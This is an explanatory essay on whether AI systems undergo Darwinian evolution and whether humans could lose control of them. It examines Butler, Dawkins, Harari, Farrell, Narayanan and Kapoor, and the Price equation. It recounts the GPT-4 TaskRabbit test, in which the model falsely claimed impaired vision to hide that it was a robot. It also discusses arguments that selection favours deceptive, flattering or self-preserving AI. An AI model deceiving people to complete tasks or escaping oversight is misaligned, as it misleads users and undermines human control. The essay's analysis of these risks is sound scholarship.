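# AI as a new evolutionary process and the possible loss of human control over information and decisions

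## The question and the ideas behind it

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers both to computer systems that do tasks such as writing, planning and proving theorems, and to the field that builds them. Developers copy these systems, alter them and drop the versions that do badly. Some historians, biologists and AI researchers see this as the start of an evolutionary process, and they fear that humans could lose control of the information they rely on or the decisions based on it. The historian Yuval Noah Harari stresses that AI is an agent and not a tool. The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argues that competition will favour selfish systems. In *Evolvable AI* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry asked under what conditions AI systems could undergo Darwinian evolution, and how people might govern them if they did.

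Critics answer that people decide which AI systems to build, keep and copy, much as breeders decide which dogs to mate, and that evolution under human control may well produce tame systems. The philosopher Maarten Boudry, one of the critics, still agrees that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be a serious threat. But as Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) note in *Reply to Boudry*, he thinks they overstate how close that threat is.

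### Four claims

The case for concern runs through four claims, which writers often make in one breath:

1. AI systems are agents. They choose among actions in pursuit of some goal without a human settling each choice.
2. AI systems evolve by natural selection. Some heritable variants leave more copies than others, and the population changes accordingly.
3. That selection favours traits that are bad for humans.
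4. Humans could lose control as a result. They could no longer direct, correct or stop AI systems on matters of importance to them.

Each of these can be true without the next. A chess engine picks its own moves in pursuit of a win, so it is an agent in this thin sense, and the best engines play far better than any human. But the copy on a player's laptop is the same program after ten thousand games, and it doesn't take control of anything because it can only move pieces on a board. Wheat, by contrast, has changed a great deal over the thousands of years that farmers have kept seed from the plants that suited them, yet it pursues no goal. Its evolution hasn't hurt the people who grow it, because selection favoured plants that fed them.

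Evolution can also do harm while people keep control. Bacteria that evolve resistance to antibiotics kill patients, but doctors still choose the drugs and hospitals still decide whom to isolate. People can also lose control of something that does not evolve. In *Artificial Life*, Farmer and Belin (1990) recall a self-copying program that spread across a US computer network in the autumn of 1988 and brought computing at many universities and national laboratories to a standstill. A person had written the program, and it spread out of control without natural selection.

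So even a good argument that AI does not evolve would leave other reasons to fear losing control, and proof that AI does evolve would not by itself show that anyone should worry. Definitions also differ most on the fourth claim. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by over 100 independent experts, uses "loss of control" only for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) uses a broader definition, under which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. An erratic program in a single laboratory could meet the broader definition without affecting anyone elsewhere.

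### Models, training and agents

Most leading AI systems rest on a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units, loosely inspired by the brain's neurons, that pass numbers to one another. Each connection between units has a strength, called a weight, which is set through training rather than by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that during training the network processes a very large body of text, images or other data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network makes a mistake, to improve its performance. The resulting model is, for practical purposes, a file of numbers together with the code that runs it. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but making an exact copy of the file costs almost nothing.

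Developers rarely build a new model from scratch. In fine-tuning, they take an existing model and train it further on a smaller set of examples, for instance to make it better at law or more polite. In distillation, they train one model on the outputs of another, and the new model picks up much of the old one's behaviour without copying its weights. Some companies publish their models' weights, which lets anyone copy and modify these open-weight models, and the companies cannot recall them.

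An AI agent is a model connected to software that lets it act, for example by buying a train ticket rather than only suggesting a train. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, the outcome of an international meeting of AI safety researchers, treats agents' direct effects on their surroundings and on the systems they connect to as the one important difference from earlier generative AI. An agent's behaviour depends on its weights, its instructions (its "prompt"), its tools and any notes it keeps. A later agent can inherit any of these from an earlier one, and a series of agents linked in this way forms a lineage.

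### What evolution requires

Evolution does not require DNA or cells. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) lists its usual ingredients as replication, heredity, variation and selection. Replication means something produces copies of itself, alone or with help. Heredity means the copies resemble their source more than they resemble other members of the population. Variation means members of the population differ, and selection means some of those differences affect how many further copies each variant leaves.

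Biologists call the expected number of copies or descendants a variant leaves its fitness. Fitness in this sense doesn't measure strength or merit, and it holds only for a given environment. Small differences in fitness compound quickly. Suppose one variant leaves 1.1 copies per round for every 1.0 its rival leaves, and begins as one per cent of the population. The ratio between the two grows by a tenth each round, so the fitter variant is in the majority after 49 rounds. No one has to intend this. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, make the same point about AI systems, which can become more common if their behaviour leads to more replication, even if they have no aim of reproducing.

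The definition also does not specify who or what does the selecting. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) recounts that Darwin modelled natural selection on the work of plant and animal breeders, with nature in the breeder's place. Müller and colleagues apply the same contrast to AI. Humans set the selection criteria and control reproduction in their breeder scenario, whereas in their ecosystem scenario selection arises from an open environment and no human controls reproduction.

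### Butler's machines

The idea that machines evolve is older than the computer. The English writer Samuel Butler spent four years in New Zealand and got a copy of Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* soon after he arrived, according to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of nineteenth-century thought about machines and evolution. On 13 June 1863, the Christchurch newspaper The Press printed Butler's letter *Darwin Among the Machines* under the pseudonym Cellarius.

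Butler treated machines as a new kingdom of life descended from the lever. He wrote that the watch had developed from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and might one day drive clocks to extinction. In his account, "subservience to the use of man" had done among machines what natural selection did among plants and animals. Butler's machines therefore evolve under human choice, as crops do. He still expected them to end up supreme, because people kept choosing to give them more power and more ability to regulate themselves, and every day more people spent their lives tending them.

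Butler expected machines to domesticate humans. Machines would need people to feed them, repair them and produce their offspring, so they would treat people as kindly as he thought people treat horses, dogs, cattle and sheep. But this conjecture overlooks competition among machines. Machines as a whole would benefit from human survival, but no particular kind of machine would gain an edge over its rivals by being helpful. Lo and Zhao, who take Butler's sentence as their starting point, raise this objection. If one AI lineage uses its own resources to help people and every lineage shares the benefit, the unhelpful lineages gain an advantage.

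Butler also wavered on how long the dependence would last. He wrote that machine reproduction would "remain always in our hands", but a few lines later he granted that machines might eventually develop reproductive organs, since people had an interest in this and machinery already helped to make machinery. The letter is mock-solemn throughout and ends with a call to destroy every machine immediately. Butler added that if this proved impossible, it would show that the servitude had already begun.

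### Dawkins and the replicator

Butler had a selecting force but no theory of copying. The biologist Richard Dawkins (1976) offered a general one in *Memes*, a chapter of his book *The Selfish Gene*. He wagered that all life anywhere evolves by the differential survival of replicators, things that make copies of themselves. Genes are the familiar example. Human culture might supply another, the meme, such as a tune, an idea, a fashion or a way of making pots, which passes from brain to brain by imitation. Successful replicators are long-lived, copied often and copied accurately, and the number of copies matters much more than how long any one of them lasts.

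Dawkins gives his best illustration in a note to the 1989 edition. Burns wrote "For auld lang syne", but nearly everyone sings "For the sake of auld lang syne". Dawkins suggests that the hiss and click of "sake" cut through a roomful of voices, so children who do not know the words pick up the wrong version. The singers gain nothing from this version and do not even prefer it; it is just easier to hear.

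Biologists call a gene selfish in this sense. Dawkins insisted that talk of purpose is shorthand. A selfish trait helps its bearer propagate and makes others propagate less, whether or not any intention lies behind it. He also wrote that once a new kind of evolution begins, it need not be subservient to the old. A replicator can spread even when it hinders the one that made it possible. For example, a gene for celibacy would normally die out, but the idea of celibacy can spread if unmarried priests have more time to preach.

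He admitted he was "on shaky ground" about accurate copying, because people change ideas as they pass them on, and in 1989 he said he was not sure that culture supports a form of Darwinism. He also did not think the replicators had to prevail, because humans can foresee consequences and act against their genes and memes. He later corrected his assumption that a harmful self-copying computer program would have to arise through a copying error in a legitimate one, because malicious programmers had written viruses on purpose.

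### Artificial life

Farmer and Belin, a physicist and a lawyer, also used computer viruses as their test case in a 1991 book chapter. They predicted that within fifty to a hundred years people would create organisms able to reproduce and evolve beyond their original design. To decide what would count as alive, they listed several properties: existence as a pattern rather than as particular matter, self-reproduction, a stored description of itself, a metabolism, interaction with the environment, interdependent parts, stability under small disturbances, and the ability to evolve. The viruses of 1990 had most of these but fell short on the last two, because a random change to the code nearly always broke it and new strains came mainly from human programmers.

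Experiments showed the same difficulty. In a simulation called VENUS, short programs mutated and competed for space in a computer's memory. Simple self-copying programs appeared that no one had written, but they never became very complex. Farmer and Belin saw the central unsolved problem as how to make self-reproducing patterns robust enough to survive change and keep evolving.

Farmer and Belin expected progress to be very fast once someone worked out how to make artificial organisms, because these could pass on improvements acquired by design. They give the example of a giraffe that decides its young would do well with longer necks and edits their genes to match. At first humans would do the editing, for commercial purposes, in a kind of symbiosis. Later the products themselves could gain the ability to edit, "creating self-modifying, autonomous tools". Farmer and Belin thought economic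 incentives made all this unavoidable, but they gave only a loose timetable because they could not tell whether the software needed a few breakthroughs or many small ones. They were just as unsure about the outcome, writing that artificial organisms could be "either the ugliest terrestrial disaster, or the most beautiful creation of humanity". Self-reproducing weapons worried them most, because an agreement to dismantle them might come too late.

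### Blackmore's third replicator

The psychologist Susan Blackmore (2010), in *Temes*, added a third replicator to Dawkins's genes and memes. In her account, genes gave rise to brains, and brains capable of imitation gave rise to memes. Memes in turn led to computers, which now store, copy, vary and select digital information. She called this information temes, short for technological memes.

The evidence in 2010 was slight, consisting of programs that recombined old texts into new essays or poems and search engines that assembled a new selection of pages for each request. Blackmore conceded that humans still did most of the varying and selecting. She told one reader that the crucial step would come when artificial systems looked for information for their own purposes. In *The Next Replicator*, Blackmore (2015) applied the idea to thinking machines, which she saw as created by the new replicator,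 much as human minds were created by memes. In *Gene and Meme*, Blackmore (2024) renamed the replicator the "treme" and required that the technology copy, vary and select information independently of human control. She pointed to the growth of AI as a sign that this independence was increasing.

Many scholars reject the whole approach. *Dreams of memes and replicator machines* (2009), a post by a former meme enthusiast on the blog Evolving Thoughts, dismissed an earlier version of the argument as handwaving and blamed its reliance on replicators. A standard complaint about memes, which Blackmore discusses at length, is that people mostly rebuild ideas from what they already know rather than copy them. This complaint is weak when applied to digital files, which machines copy almost perfectly. Selection is a harder problem for her. Her definition of a third replicator requires independence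 from human control, but the definition is not evidence that this independence exists. If people still choose which models to keep and copy, there is no third replicator yet, however fast digital information multiplies.

Blackmore doubts that such choices have much effect. She argues that nobody can control a vast evolutionary process from the inside, and that humans may end up as little more than energy suppliers, like the mitochondria that other cells took in long ago. She accepts that genetic engineers affect biological evolution but says they do not control it. However, a dog breeder does not need to control evolution as a whole to decide which dogs mate.

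## The claim that AI is an agent in information networks

In *Nexus*, his 2024 history of information networks, Harari bases his claim that AI is an agent on a theory of how large societies hold together. He points out that a chimpanzee community usually has 20 to 60 members and rarely as many as 200. Early human bands were just as small. Today the Catholic Church has about 1.4 billion members and trade connects some 8 billion people, nearly all of them strangers to one another. Harari attributes the difference to information networks, made up of people, documents and machines that exchange messages. A society forms beliefs and makes decisions through these networks. He argues that earlier inventions only carried the messages, whereas AI is a member of the network.

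### From shared stories to new members

The argument begins with the claim that strangers cooperate because they know the same stories. A story about a god, a nation or a currency can connect any number of people, even if it isn't true. Later, written laws, contracts and tax records let states keep track of more than anyone could remember. In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, a 2024 interview with Noema magazine, Harari gives the example of a brilliant physicist who wants to build an atom bomb. She needs miners, builders and farmers to help her, and an ideology will motivate them better than the physics will.

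Australian Book Review's *Out of the loop* (2024), a mostly favourable review of the book, finds this view of history stimulating but simplified, and notes that Harari sometimes cherry-picks his examples. Force, kinship and profit also hold societies together, but the argument requires only that stories matter enough to give whoever writes and selects them power over what a society does.

Harari's next premise is that humans have always done this writing and selecting. People decided what the printing press printed and which cities the atom bomb destroyed. Gramophones played music but did not compose any. This is true, but tools that decide nothing have still changed what networks carry in ways nobody planned. Robinson's 2026 review in the magazine Philosophy Now, *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari*, retells the book's account of the European witch hunts, in which printing spread tales of a vast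 satanic conspiracy across the continent, with terrible results.

Harari says AI is different because it makes decisions and produces new ideas. Computers already help decide who gets a mortgage, a job or a prison sentence. His favourite example of a new idea is a move that Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo made in 2016, when it beat a leading master of the board game Go. Robinson recounts that the move baffled expert observers and contradicted what they knew of Go strategy, yet proved decisive.

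Harari concludes that AI changes the structure of information networks. People used to deal with other people directly or through stories and documents. Now computers also send messages to people and to other computers, and a chain of decisions can run from start to finish without involving a human.

Chains of this kind existed before chatbots. On 6 May 2010 a US investment firm used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program set its pace by the volume of trading, regardless of price. According to a report by US market regulators, high-speed trading programs then passed contracts back and forth, trading more than 27,000 in 14 seconds while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings. The selling program responded to the high volume by selling faster, and prices collapsed. They began to recover after the exchange's computers halted trading for five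 seconds. Nobody intended the crash, although people had chosen every rule these simple programs followed.

Harari put the argument more strongly at Davos in January 2026, saying in the World Economic Forum's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026) that AI will take over whatever consists of words, including law, books and religions based on scripture. This goes too far. A law has force because judges, police and officials act on it, and a program that drafts better laws than any lawyer has no power until someone adopts its drafts. The risk Harari describes depends on how much authority people give to AI, and its skill with language is only one reason they might give it any.

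### The amoeba and the dinosaur

In the Noema interview, Harari says AI is now at its "amoeba stage". Organisms needed billions of years to get from single cells to dinosaurs, but he thinks AI may need only about 20 years because digital evolution is much faster. He expects the AI equivalent of a Tyrannosaurus rex by 2040 or 2050.

This is an analogy, and Harari does not say what the heritable variants are in the case of AI, how they reproduce or why some would do better than others. He predicts a large and rapid gain in capability, but engineering alone can produce that. Aircraft do not reproduce, yet engineers went from the Wright brothers' first flight to the first jet in 36 years.

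Comparing AI to an amoeba also wrongly implies that amoebas are an early stage of larger animals such as dinosaurs. Living amoebas have been evolving for as long as humans have, and most single-celled lineages never evolved into anything larger. The comparison therefore gives no reason to expect an AI equivalent of a dinosaur and no way to predict when one would appear.

Harari came closer to a theory of selection at Davos, where he said that four billion years of evolution show that "anything that wants to survive learns to lie and manipulate". But grass has thrived without deception. Some orchids do deceive male insects by imitating females, but orchids don't want or learn anything. Selection favours deception where it helps the deceiver reproduce. Whether deception helps AI systems spread depends on who copies them and why, which Harari doesn't discuss.

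In the Noema interview, Harari says that AI will eventually decide "even which new AIs to develop". If that happened, people would no longer be doing the selecting, and something like the ecosystem scenario of Müller and colleagues would follow, but he does not develop the point. In The Nerve's *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026), a conversation held in London in October, he calls the present potentially the most important moment in the evolution of life because people are creating something inorganic that could become more intelligent and powerful than they are. This claim is about how much AI matters and does not depend on whether AI itself evolves.

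### What makes something an agent

In *Yuval Noah Harari*, an interview by Jiménez Barca (2026) for the newspaper El País, Harari defines a tool as something in a person's hands that the person fully controls. He says a tool may be very dangerous but makes no decisions, whereas an agent is "an entity that makes decisions".

The claim then depends on what counts as a "decision", which Harari leaves undefined. If a thermostat makes a decision when it turns on the heating while everyone is asleep, then it is an agent, and such agents have existed for over a century. Harari also said at Davos that an agent can learn and change by itself, and in the Noema interview that if people can anticipate everything a system will do, it isn't AI. These conditions rule out the thermostat, but they also rule out some of his own examples. Many banks score loan applicants with a fixed formula, and anyone who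 has the formula can work out the result in advance. Unpredictability isn't enough to make something an agent either, because nobody can forecast a storm a month ahead and a storm is not an agent.

In *Discovering Agents* (2022), Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a more exact test, defining agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world in a different way. Suppose an electrician wires a thermostat to an air conditioner by mistake. When the room gets cold, the thermostat switches the air conditioner on and leaves it on as the room gets colder, so the thermostat fails the test. A person in the same room would notice and turn the air conditioner off.

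Philosophers have usually required more of an agent. In Donald Davidson's 1963 account, which became standard, an action is something done for a reason, and the reason consists of a desire and a belief. For example, someone presses a switch because she wants light and believes the switch will provide it. Whether any machine has desires and beliefs is disputed. Daniel Dennett held that a system has them if attributing them to it is a reliable way to predict what it does, and by that standard a good chess engine wants to win. Robinson, by contrast, holds that AI only simulates thought. He also reports that Harari concedes "goal" is a problematic word for the language model GPT-4, because it implies a desire and GPT-4 has none.

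Six examples show how far apart the definitions are.

| System | Does it make decisions? (Harari) | Would it act differently if its actions had different effects? (Kenton and colleagues) | Does it act on beliefs and desires? (Davidson) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printing press | No | No | No |
| Thermostat | Yes, if switching counts as deciding | No | No, on most views |
| Chess engine | Yes | Yes, within the game | Disputed |
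| Credit-scoring model | Yes, if the bank always follows the score | No, until someone retrains it | No |
| Corporation | Yes, through its staff | Yes | Disputed |
| Language-model agent with tools | Yes | Often | Disputed |

The credit-scoring model would give the same applicant the same score even if the bank started lending only to people with bad scores, so it behaves much more like the thermostat than like a loan officer. An agent built on a language model, by contrast, can read the error message when a command fails and try another route, or look for a website's new address if the site has moved. Harari's slogan therefore fits some AI systems well, but it does not fit many of the systems that decide about loans and jobs, which he names most often.

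Even when an AI system selects an option, a person may still make the final decision. In the Noema interview, Harari discussed the Israeli army's use of AI to find targets in Gaza. Some people he had spoken to said that soldiers bombed what the system selected, with very little oversight. Others said that analysts thoroughly checked each target first. Harari did not know whom to believe and thought that practice had probably varied. The software could have been identical in both accounts. Whether its selections determined who died depended on how much time people had to check them and how willing they were to do so.

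Harari's argument also depends on AI having aims of its own. At Davos he compared leaders who adopt AI to Vortigern, the king of the Britons who, in the traditional story, hired Anglo-Saxon mercenaries to fight his enemies and then lost the country to them. The mercenaries already wanted land and wealth when Vortigern hired them, so the comparison holds only if AI systems also have aims, or at least behave as though they do.

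He bases this on recent experience, saying that AI agents have acquired the will to survive and learned to lie. The example of lying in *Nexus* comes from tests of GPT-4, which could not solve one of the puzzles that websites use to tell humans from programs. As Robinson tells it, the model turned to TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model said no and claimed to have impaired vision. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell pointed out in 2023 that human testers had given the model more direction and hints than most retellings mention. The model did come up with the excuse itself, however. The episode is good evidence that a model will deceive someone to finish a task, but it has no bearing on whether AI has a will to survive, since nothing threatened the model and its testers gave it the task.

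### Facebook in Myanmar

Harari's main example, Facebook's recommendation algorithms in Myanmar, is older than GPT-4 and involves much simpler software. The Monday Morning Memo's *How Facebook’s Algorithms Fueled Anti-Muslim Hate in Myanmar* reprints the central passage from *Nexus*. In August 2017 Myanmar's army began a campaign of killing and burning that drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, into Bangladesh. Hatred of Muslims had been spreading on Facebook for years, much of it from Wirathu, a Buddhist monk. Facebook admitted that in 2016–17 it had not done enough to stop people from using its platform to incite violence. Harari thinks this makes the company sound merely negligent and puts most of the blame on users. He argues that its algorithms resembled newspaper editors more than printing presses, because they were "making active and fateful decisions by themselves"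 when they recommended Wirathu's posts to hundreds of thousands of people.

Harari contrasts Wirathu with another monk, Vithuddha, who sheltered more than eight hundred Muslims in his monastery. When rioters demanded that he give them up, he said they would have to kill him too. Harari writes that the algorithms could have recommended cooking classes or sermons on compassion, but chose conspiracy theories.

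The way feed-ranking systems work helps clarify how much of this was the algorithm's doing. Such a system estimates how likely a user is to respond to each available post in various ways, such as liking it or commenting on it. It multiplies each probability by a weight set by the company, adds up the results for each post, and puts the post with the highest total at the top.

In an invented example, one post is a sermon on compassion, with a 10 per cent chance of a like and a 1 per cent chance of a comment. Another is a rumour about Muslims, with a 6 per cent chance of a like and a 5 per cent chance of a comment, because people argue about it. If a like counts for 1 and a comment for 5, the sermon scores 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15 and the rumour scores 0.06 + 0.25 = 0.31, so the rumour ranks higher. If comments count for nothing, the sermon ranks higher, by 0.10 to 0.06. The rumour ranks higher whenever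 a comment counts for more than a like.

Harari is right that nothing in this calculation refers to hatred or to Muslims, and that no employee has to pick the rumour. Such a system also passes Kenton's test if the retraining counts as part of it, because the system would have learned to recommend something else if hatred had bored people in Myanmar. It was therefore an agent, at least in the thin sense in which a chess engine is one.

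The company, however, chose the goal and made many other decisions itself. Kissane lists several in *Meta in Myanmar, Part IV*, the last part of a long history of the case. Facebook, whose parent company is now called Meta, responded to deadly violence in 2012 with hopelessly inadequate moderation. It ran payment programmes that, together with its recommendation algorithms, devastated the country's new and fragile online information sphere. It also let a huge covert influence operation flourish in Burmese before and during the worst of the violence, although it knew of similar campaigns based on fake accounts and fake likes. The New York Times reported in 2018 that Myanmar's military had run such an operation.

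Facebook neglected moderation in more than one country. Kissane's *Meta in Myanmar, Part III* quotes a disclosure by the whistleblower Frances Haugen, which says internal records showed that Facebook removed as little as 3 to 5 per cent of hate speech. Literary Review's *Are You Outraged Yet*, a review of the journalist Max Fisher's book on social media, says that Facebook and YouTube received many warnings about their algorithms years before the genocide began. In 2013 Facebook's chief product officer acknowledged that people were using the platform in places with languages and cultures "we don't understand".

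This evidence counts against Harari's phrase "by themselves". In the Noema interview, he says that nobody told the algorithms to spread hatred, and that they did something unexpected because that is what AI does. The effect may have been unexpected at first, but after the warnings, people at the company knew about it and decided to keep running the system.

It is harder to tell how much the recommendations added to the violence. Amnesty International, in a passage quoted by the technology writer Ben Werdmuller, concluded that Meta's algorithms "proactively amplified and promoted content" that incited hatred of the Rohingya from as early as 2012. But very few people in Myanmar were online in 2012, and communal violence broke out that year anyway. Soldiers carried out the 2017 campaign under orders from their generals. Nobody can test what would have happened if the feed had shown the newest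 posts first. The algorithms very probably helped make hatred of the Rohingya more common and more acceptable, but the killing might have happened without them.

### A way to use what other people know

Some scholars think that calling AI an "agent" misdirects the debate. Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argued in *Science* in 2025 that large AI models are cultural and social technologies, which let people use information that others have accumulated. They group these models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. A market price condenses what thousands of buyers and sellers know, a government form reduces a person's life to a few categories, and a language model condenses an enormous body of text and can produce new combinations of it on request. All of these lose detail and shift power, so Farrell and colleagues would use the social sciences to study AI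 models, as scholars already do with markets and bureaucracies.

The theory of Farrell and colleagues explains some of Harari's evidence better than he does. At Davos he reported that AIs had coined a word for humans, "the Watchers". But the word already names a group of angels in the ancient Book of Enoch, and comic books have used it for decades. A model trained on human writing that calls its observers Watchers is probably recombining what people wrote, as the theory predicts, and the word gives no insight into what AI systems think of people.

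The theory works less well for agents that act. Unlike a library, an AI agent can book a flight, and what it does next depends on how its earlier steps turned out. Not all AI draws on human culture, either. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go from only the rules and millions of games against itself, with no human games to study. It then won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. Developers now also train language models by trial and error on problems whose answers a computer can check, so some of what these models do comes from what worked in training rather than from what people wrote.

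Like Farrell and colleagues, Harari sees AI as the latest in a series of information technologies that began with stories and documents. They disagree about whether AI can act without someone using it. Farrell and colleagues better describe a chatbot that answers a question, while Harari better describes software that works for hours on a one-sentence instruction.

### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, reject Harari's contrast more directly. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* describes AI as a tool that people can and should remain in control of. They use "normal" to include technologies as important as electricity and the internet, and they expect AI to change society at the speed at which people and institutions change. They distinguish inventing a method from building products on it, and both from the slow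 spread of those products. Factories, for instance, gained little from electricity until their owners had redesigned the buildings and the work around it, which took decades.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think that control has more forms than Harari allows. In the Noema interview, he says that people who want to build in safety mechanisms fail to understand that they are dealing with an alien agent that acts on its own. Narayanan and Kapoor list methods that don't depend on predicting each action. Companies can audit and monitor a system, give it only the access its task requires, and install a circuit breaker that stops it when something goes wrong. The five-second pause in May 2010 worked this way, and no one at the exchange needed to understand the trading programs. Narayanan and Kapoor expect businesses to want such controls, because a system that nobody can control makes too many costly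 mistakes.

Harari's best reply is the example of social media. Recommendation algorithms reached billions of people within about a decade, before most governments had any rules for them. At Davos he told leaders that if they did not want bots to act as persons on social media, they should have acted ten years earlier. The Myanmar case also weakens the argument from business incentives. A trading firm loses money when its own program makes errors, but Facebook's errors mostly harmed people who were not its customers, and it earned money from engagement whether the posts were sermons or rumours.

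Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a "tool" in their essay partly as a recommendation. They want people to build and govern AI so that it stays under control, and they think this is feasible. Harari also said, in the conversation The Nerve published, that people are still in control and can stay in control if they make the right decisions. The dispute is mainly about how long ordinary safeguards would keep working as AI systems grow more capable, and the definition of an agent cannot settle that.

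### Who answers for an agent

Calling AI an agent may also give the companies that make or use it an excuse, because they can say the algorithm made the decision. For example, an Air Canada chatbot wrongly told a passenger whose grandmother had died that he could claim a reduced bereavement fare after his trip. When he took the airline to a Canadian tribunal, the airline argued in effect that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and in 2024 ordered the airline to pay.

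People can use software as an excuse even when it is not an agent in any interesting sense. The Australian Book Review discusses Robodebt, an Australian government scheme meant to catch people who had cheated the welfare system. Its core step was to divide a person's yearly income evenly across 26 fortnights. A student who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and nothing in the second would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including the fortnights when she rightly claimed benefits. The government would then demand those benefits back. The flaw was in a division anyone could do on paper, though the review refers to flawed AI algorithms. The review puts part of the blame on politicians who leave compassion and due diligence to an algorithm.

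Harari uses the word "agent" to hold the company responsible, not to excuse it. He objects to Facebook's statement because it leaves out what the company's own algorithms did. If they acted as editors, then Facebook was a publisher that edited very badly, which is worse than being a host that failed to monitor its users. Law and custom don't treat agency as something that only one party can have. An employer answers for harm that an employee does at work, and a dog's owner answers for its bites. To excuse the makers, one would also have to show that they could not have known about the harm or done anything about it, but in Myanmar they could have.

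### Companies and markets as earlier deciders

Critics can also object that non-human deciders are nothing new. Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that a well-organised group can be an agent in its own right, because it can form views and aims and act on them. They reason that a group's view can differ from what most of its members think. Suppose a board of three directors will build a plant only if it is both safe and profitable. One director thinks it is both, another thinks it is safe but not profitable, and the third thinks it is profitable but not safe. The board therefore votes two to one that the plant is safe and two to one that it is profitable. If the board follows these findings, it builds the plant, although two of the three directors are against building it.

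Markets don't even have a board. In 1945, the economist Friedrich Hayek described how a shortage of tin raises its price, which leads people all over the world to use less of it. Most of them don't know what caused the shortage, and nobody has told them to save tin. Farrell and Shalizi had already compared AI with markets and bureaucracies in The Economist in 2023, describing the latter two as older monsters that humans learned to live with.

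This undercuts Harari's claim that AI is the first technology able to make decisions by itself, at least if companies and markets count as technologies. The claim also fits badly with a passage in *Nexus* where Harari, summarizing his earlier book *Homo Deus*, writes that animals, states and markets are all information networks that take in data and make decisions. If states and markets make decisions, then non-human decision-making existed long before AI.

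He could reply that these older decision-makers work through people. A board needs directors, a ministry needs clerks and an army needs soldiers. Any of them can refuse an order, leak a document or work slowly, and regimes have often failed because too many of them did. Vithuddha had such a choice when the rioters came to his monastery. A program that takes over a clerk's or a soldier's job may also refuse some orders if its training has led it to, but whoever controls the training can remove the refusal from every copy at once.

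## Whether AI systems meet the conditions for natural selection

A company can fill its offices with AI agents because a manager decides to. The mix of agents in use can also change because some variants leave more copies than others, and in that case natural selection is at work. The biologist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970 what this requires. His three conditions, which the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2007) quotes in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, are in substance:

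1. Variation: members of a population differ in form, physiology or behaviour.
2. Differential reproduction: members with different traits survive and reproduce at different rates.
3. Heredity: parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations.

Godfrey-Smith thinks the heredity condition is too strict, because a trait can spread even if fitness is not heritable. Suppose developers widely copy a model that is especially good at the questions on this year's most popular leaderboard. If the leaderboard changes next year, the skill will no longer give the copies an advantage, but it will be more common than before because they inherited it.

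Hendrycks argues that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions because there are many of them, they differ in fitness, and developers keep and copy some of their features more than others. Boudry and Friederich's *The Selfish Machine* rejects the forecast he builds on this but agrees that AI meets the minimal definition of natural selection. It adds that many ordinary markets meet the definition too. In these markets, products differ, new ones descend from old ones, and shoppers decide which lines continue.

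A process can meet these minimal conditions and still have large effects. In the earlier example, the variant with a 10 per cent advantage grows from 1 per cent of the population to 54 per cent after 50 generations and over 99 per cent after 100. How long that takes depends on what is reproducing. A hundred generations take about two days for bacteria that divide every half-hour, a little over three months for a prompt that people revise every day, and 33 years for a company that releases a new model every four months.

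### The Price equation

Lewontin's conditions don't say how much of a change selection accounts for. In 1970 George Price, an American working in London, published an equation that does:

change in mean trait = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w Δz)/w̄

z is a member's value for some trait, w is the number of copies the member leaves, and w̄ is the average of w across the population. Δz is the difference between a member's trait and the average trait of its copies. Cov is covariance, which is positive if members with more of the trait tend to leave more copies, and E is the average over all members. Cov(w, z)/w̄ is therefore the selection term. E(w Δz)/w̄ is the transmission term, which covers everything that makes copies differ from their source and gives more weight to members that leave more copies.

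Suppose a company runs 1,000 coding agents. Half are version A, which passes 40 per cent of the company's tests, and half are version B, which passes 50 per cent, so the average pass rate is 45 per cent. In the next round, the company runs 400 copies of A and 600 of B. If the copies are exact, the average rises to 46 per cent, and selection accounts for the entire increase. Now suppose engineers also rewrite the software, so that each copy's pass rate is 20 percentage points higher than its source's. The average rises to 66 per cent, with 1 point of the increase coming from selection and 20 from transmission, the change between source and copy. If the company had copied A and B equally, the average would still have reached 65 per cent.

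Deliberate redesign counts toward the transmission term of the Price equation, so AI can change very quickly with hardly any selection. For example, when a company switches all its users to a new model overnight, the average model in use improves even though no variant left more descendants than another.

The terms can also cancel out. If people prefer chatbots that flatter them, flattering models spread and the selection term is positive. But if developers retrain every new version to flatter less, by enough to offset that increase, average flattery stays the same even though Lewontin's conditions hold throughout.

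Price's equation is an identity that holds for any population whose members have ancestors, so it can't explain why a trait spread. How it divides a change between selection and transmission also depends on what one counts. The engineers in the example may have found their 20 points by trying fifty rewrites and discarding forty-nine. That gain is transmission if we count running agents, but mostly selection if we count candidate rewrites.

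Changing what is inherited can also be much faster than waiting for the right variant to spread, as Lo and Zhao (2026) show in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*. In their model, the environment changes, and only a small lineage already has the behaviour that now works best. If behaviour is fixed, the population adapts only as that lineage outgrows the rest. This takes roughly three times as long if the lineage starts as one in a million of the population rather than one in a hundred. The model leaves out mutation, so if no lineage has the right behaviour, selection cannot produce it.

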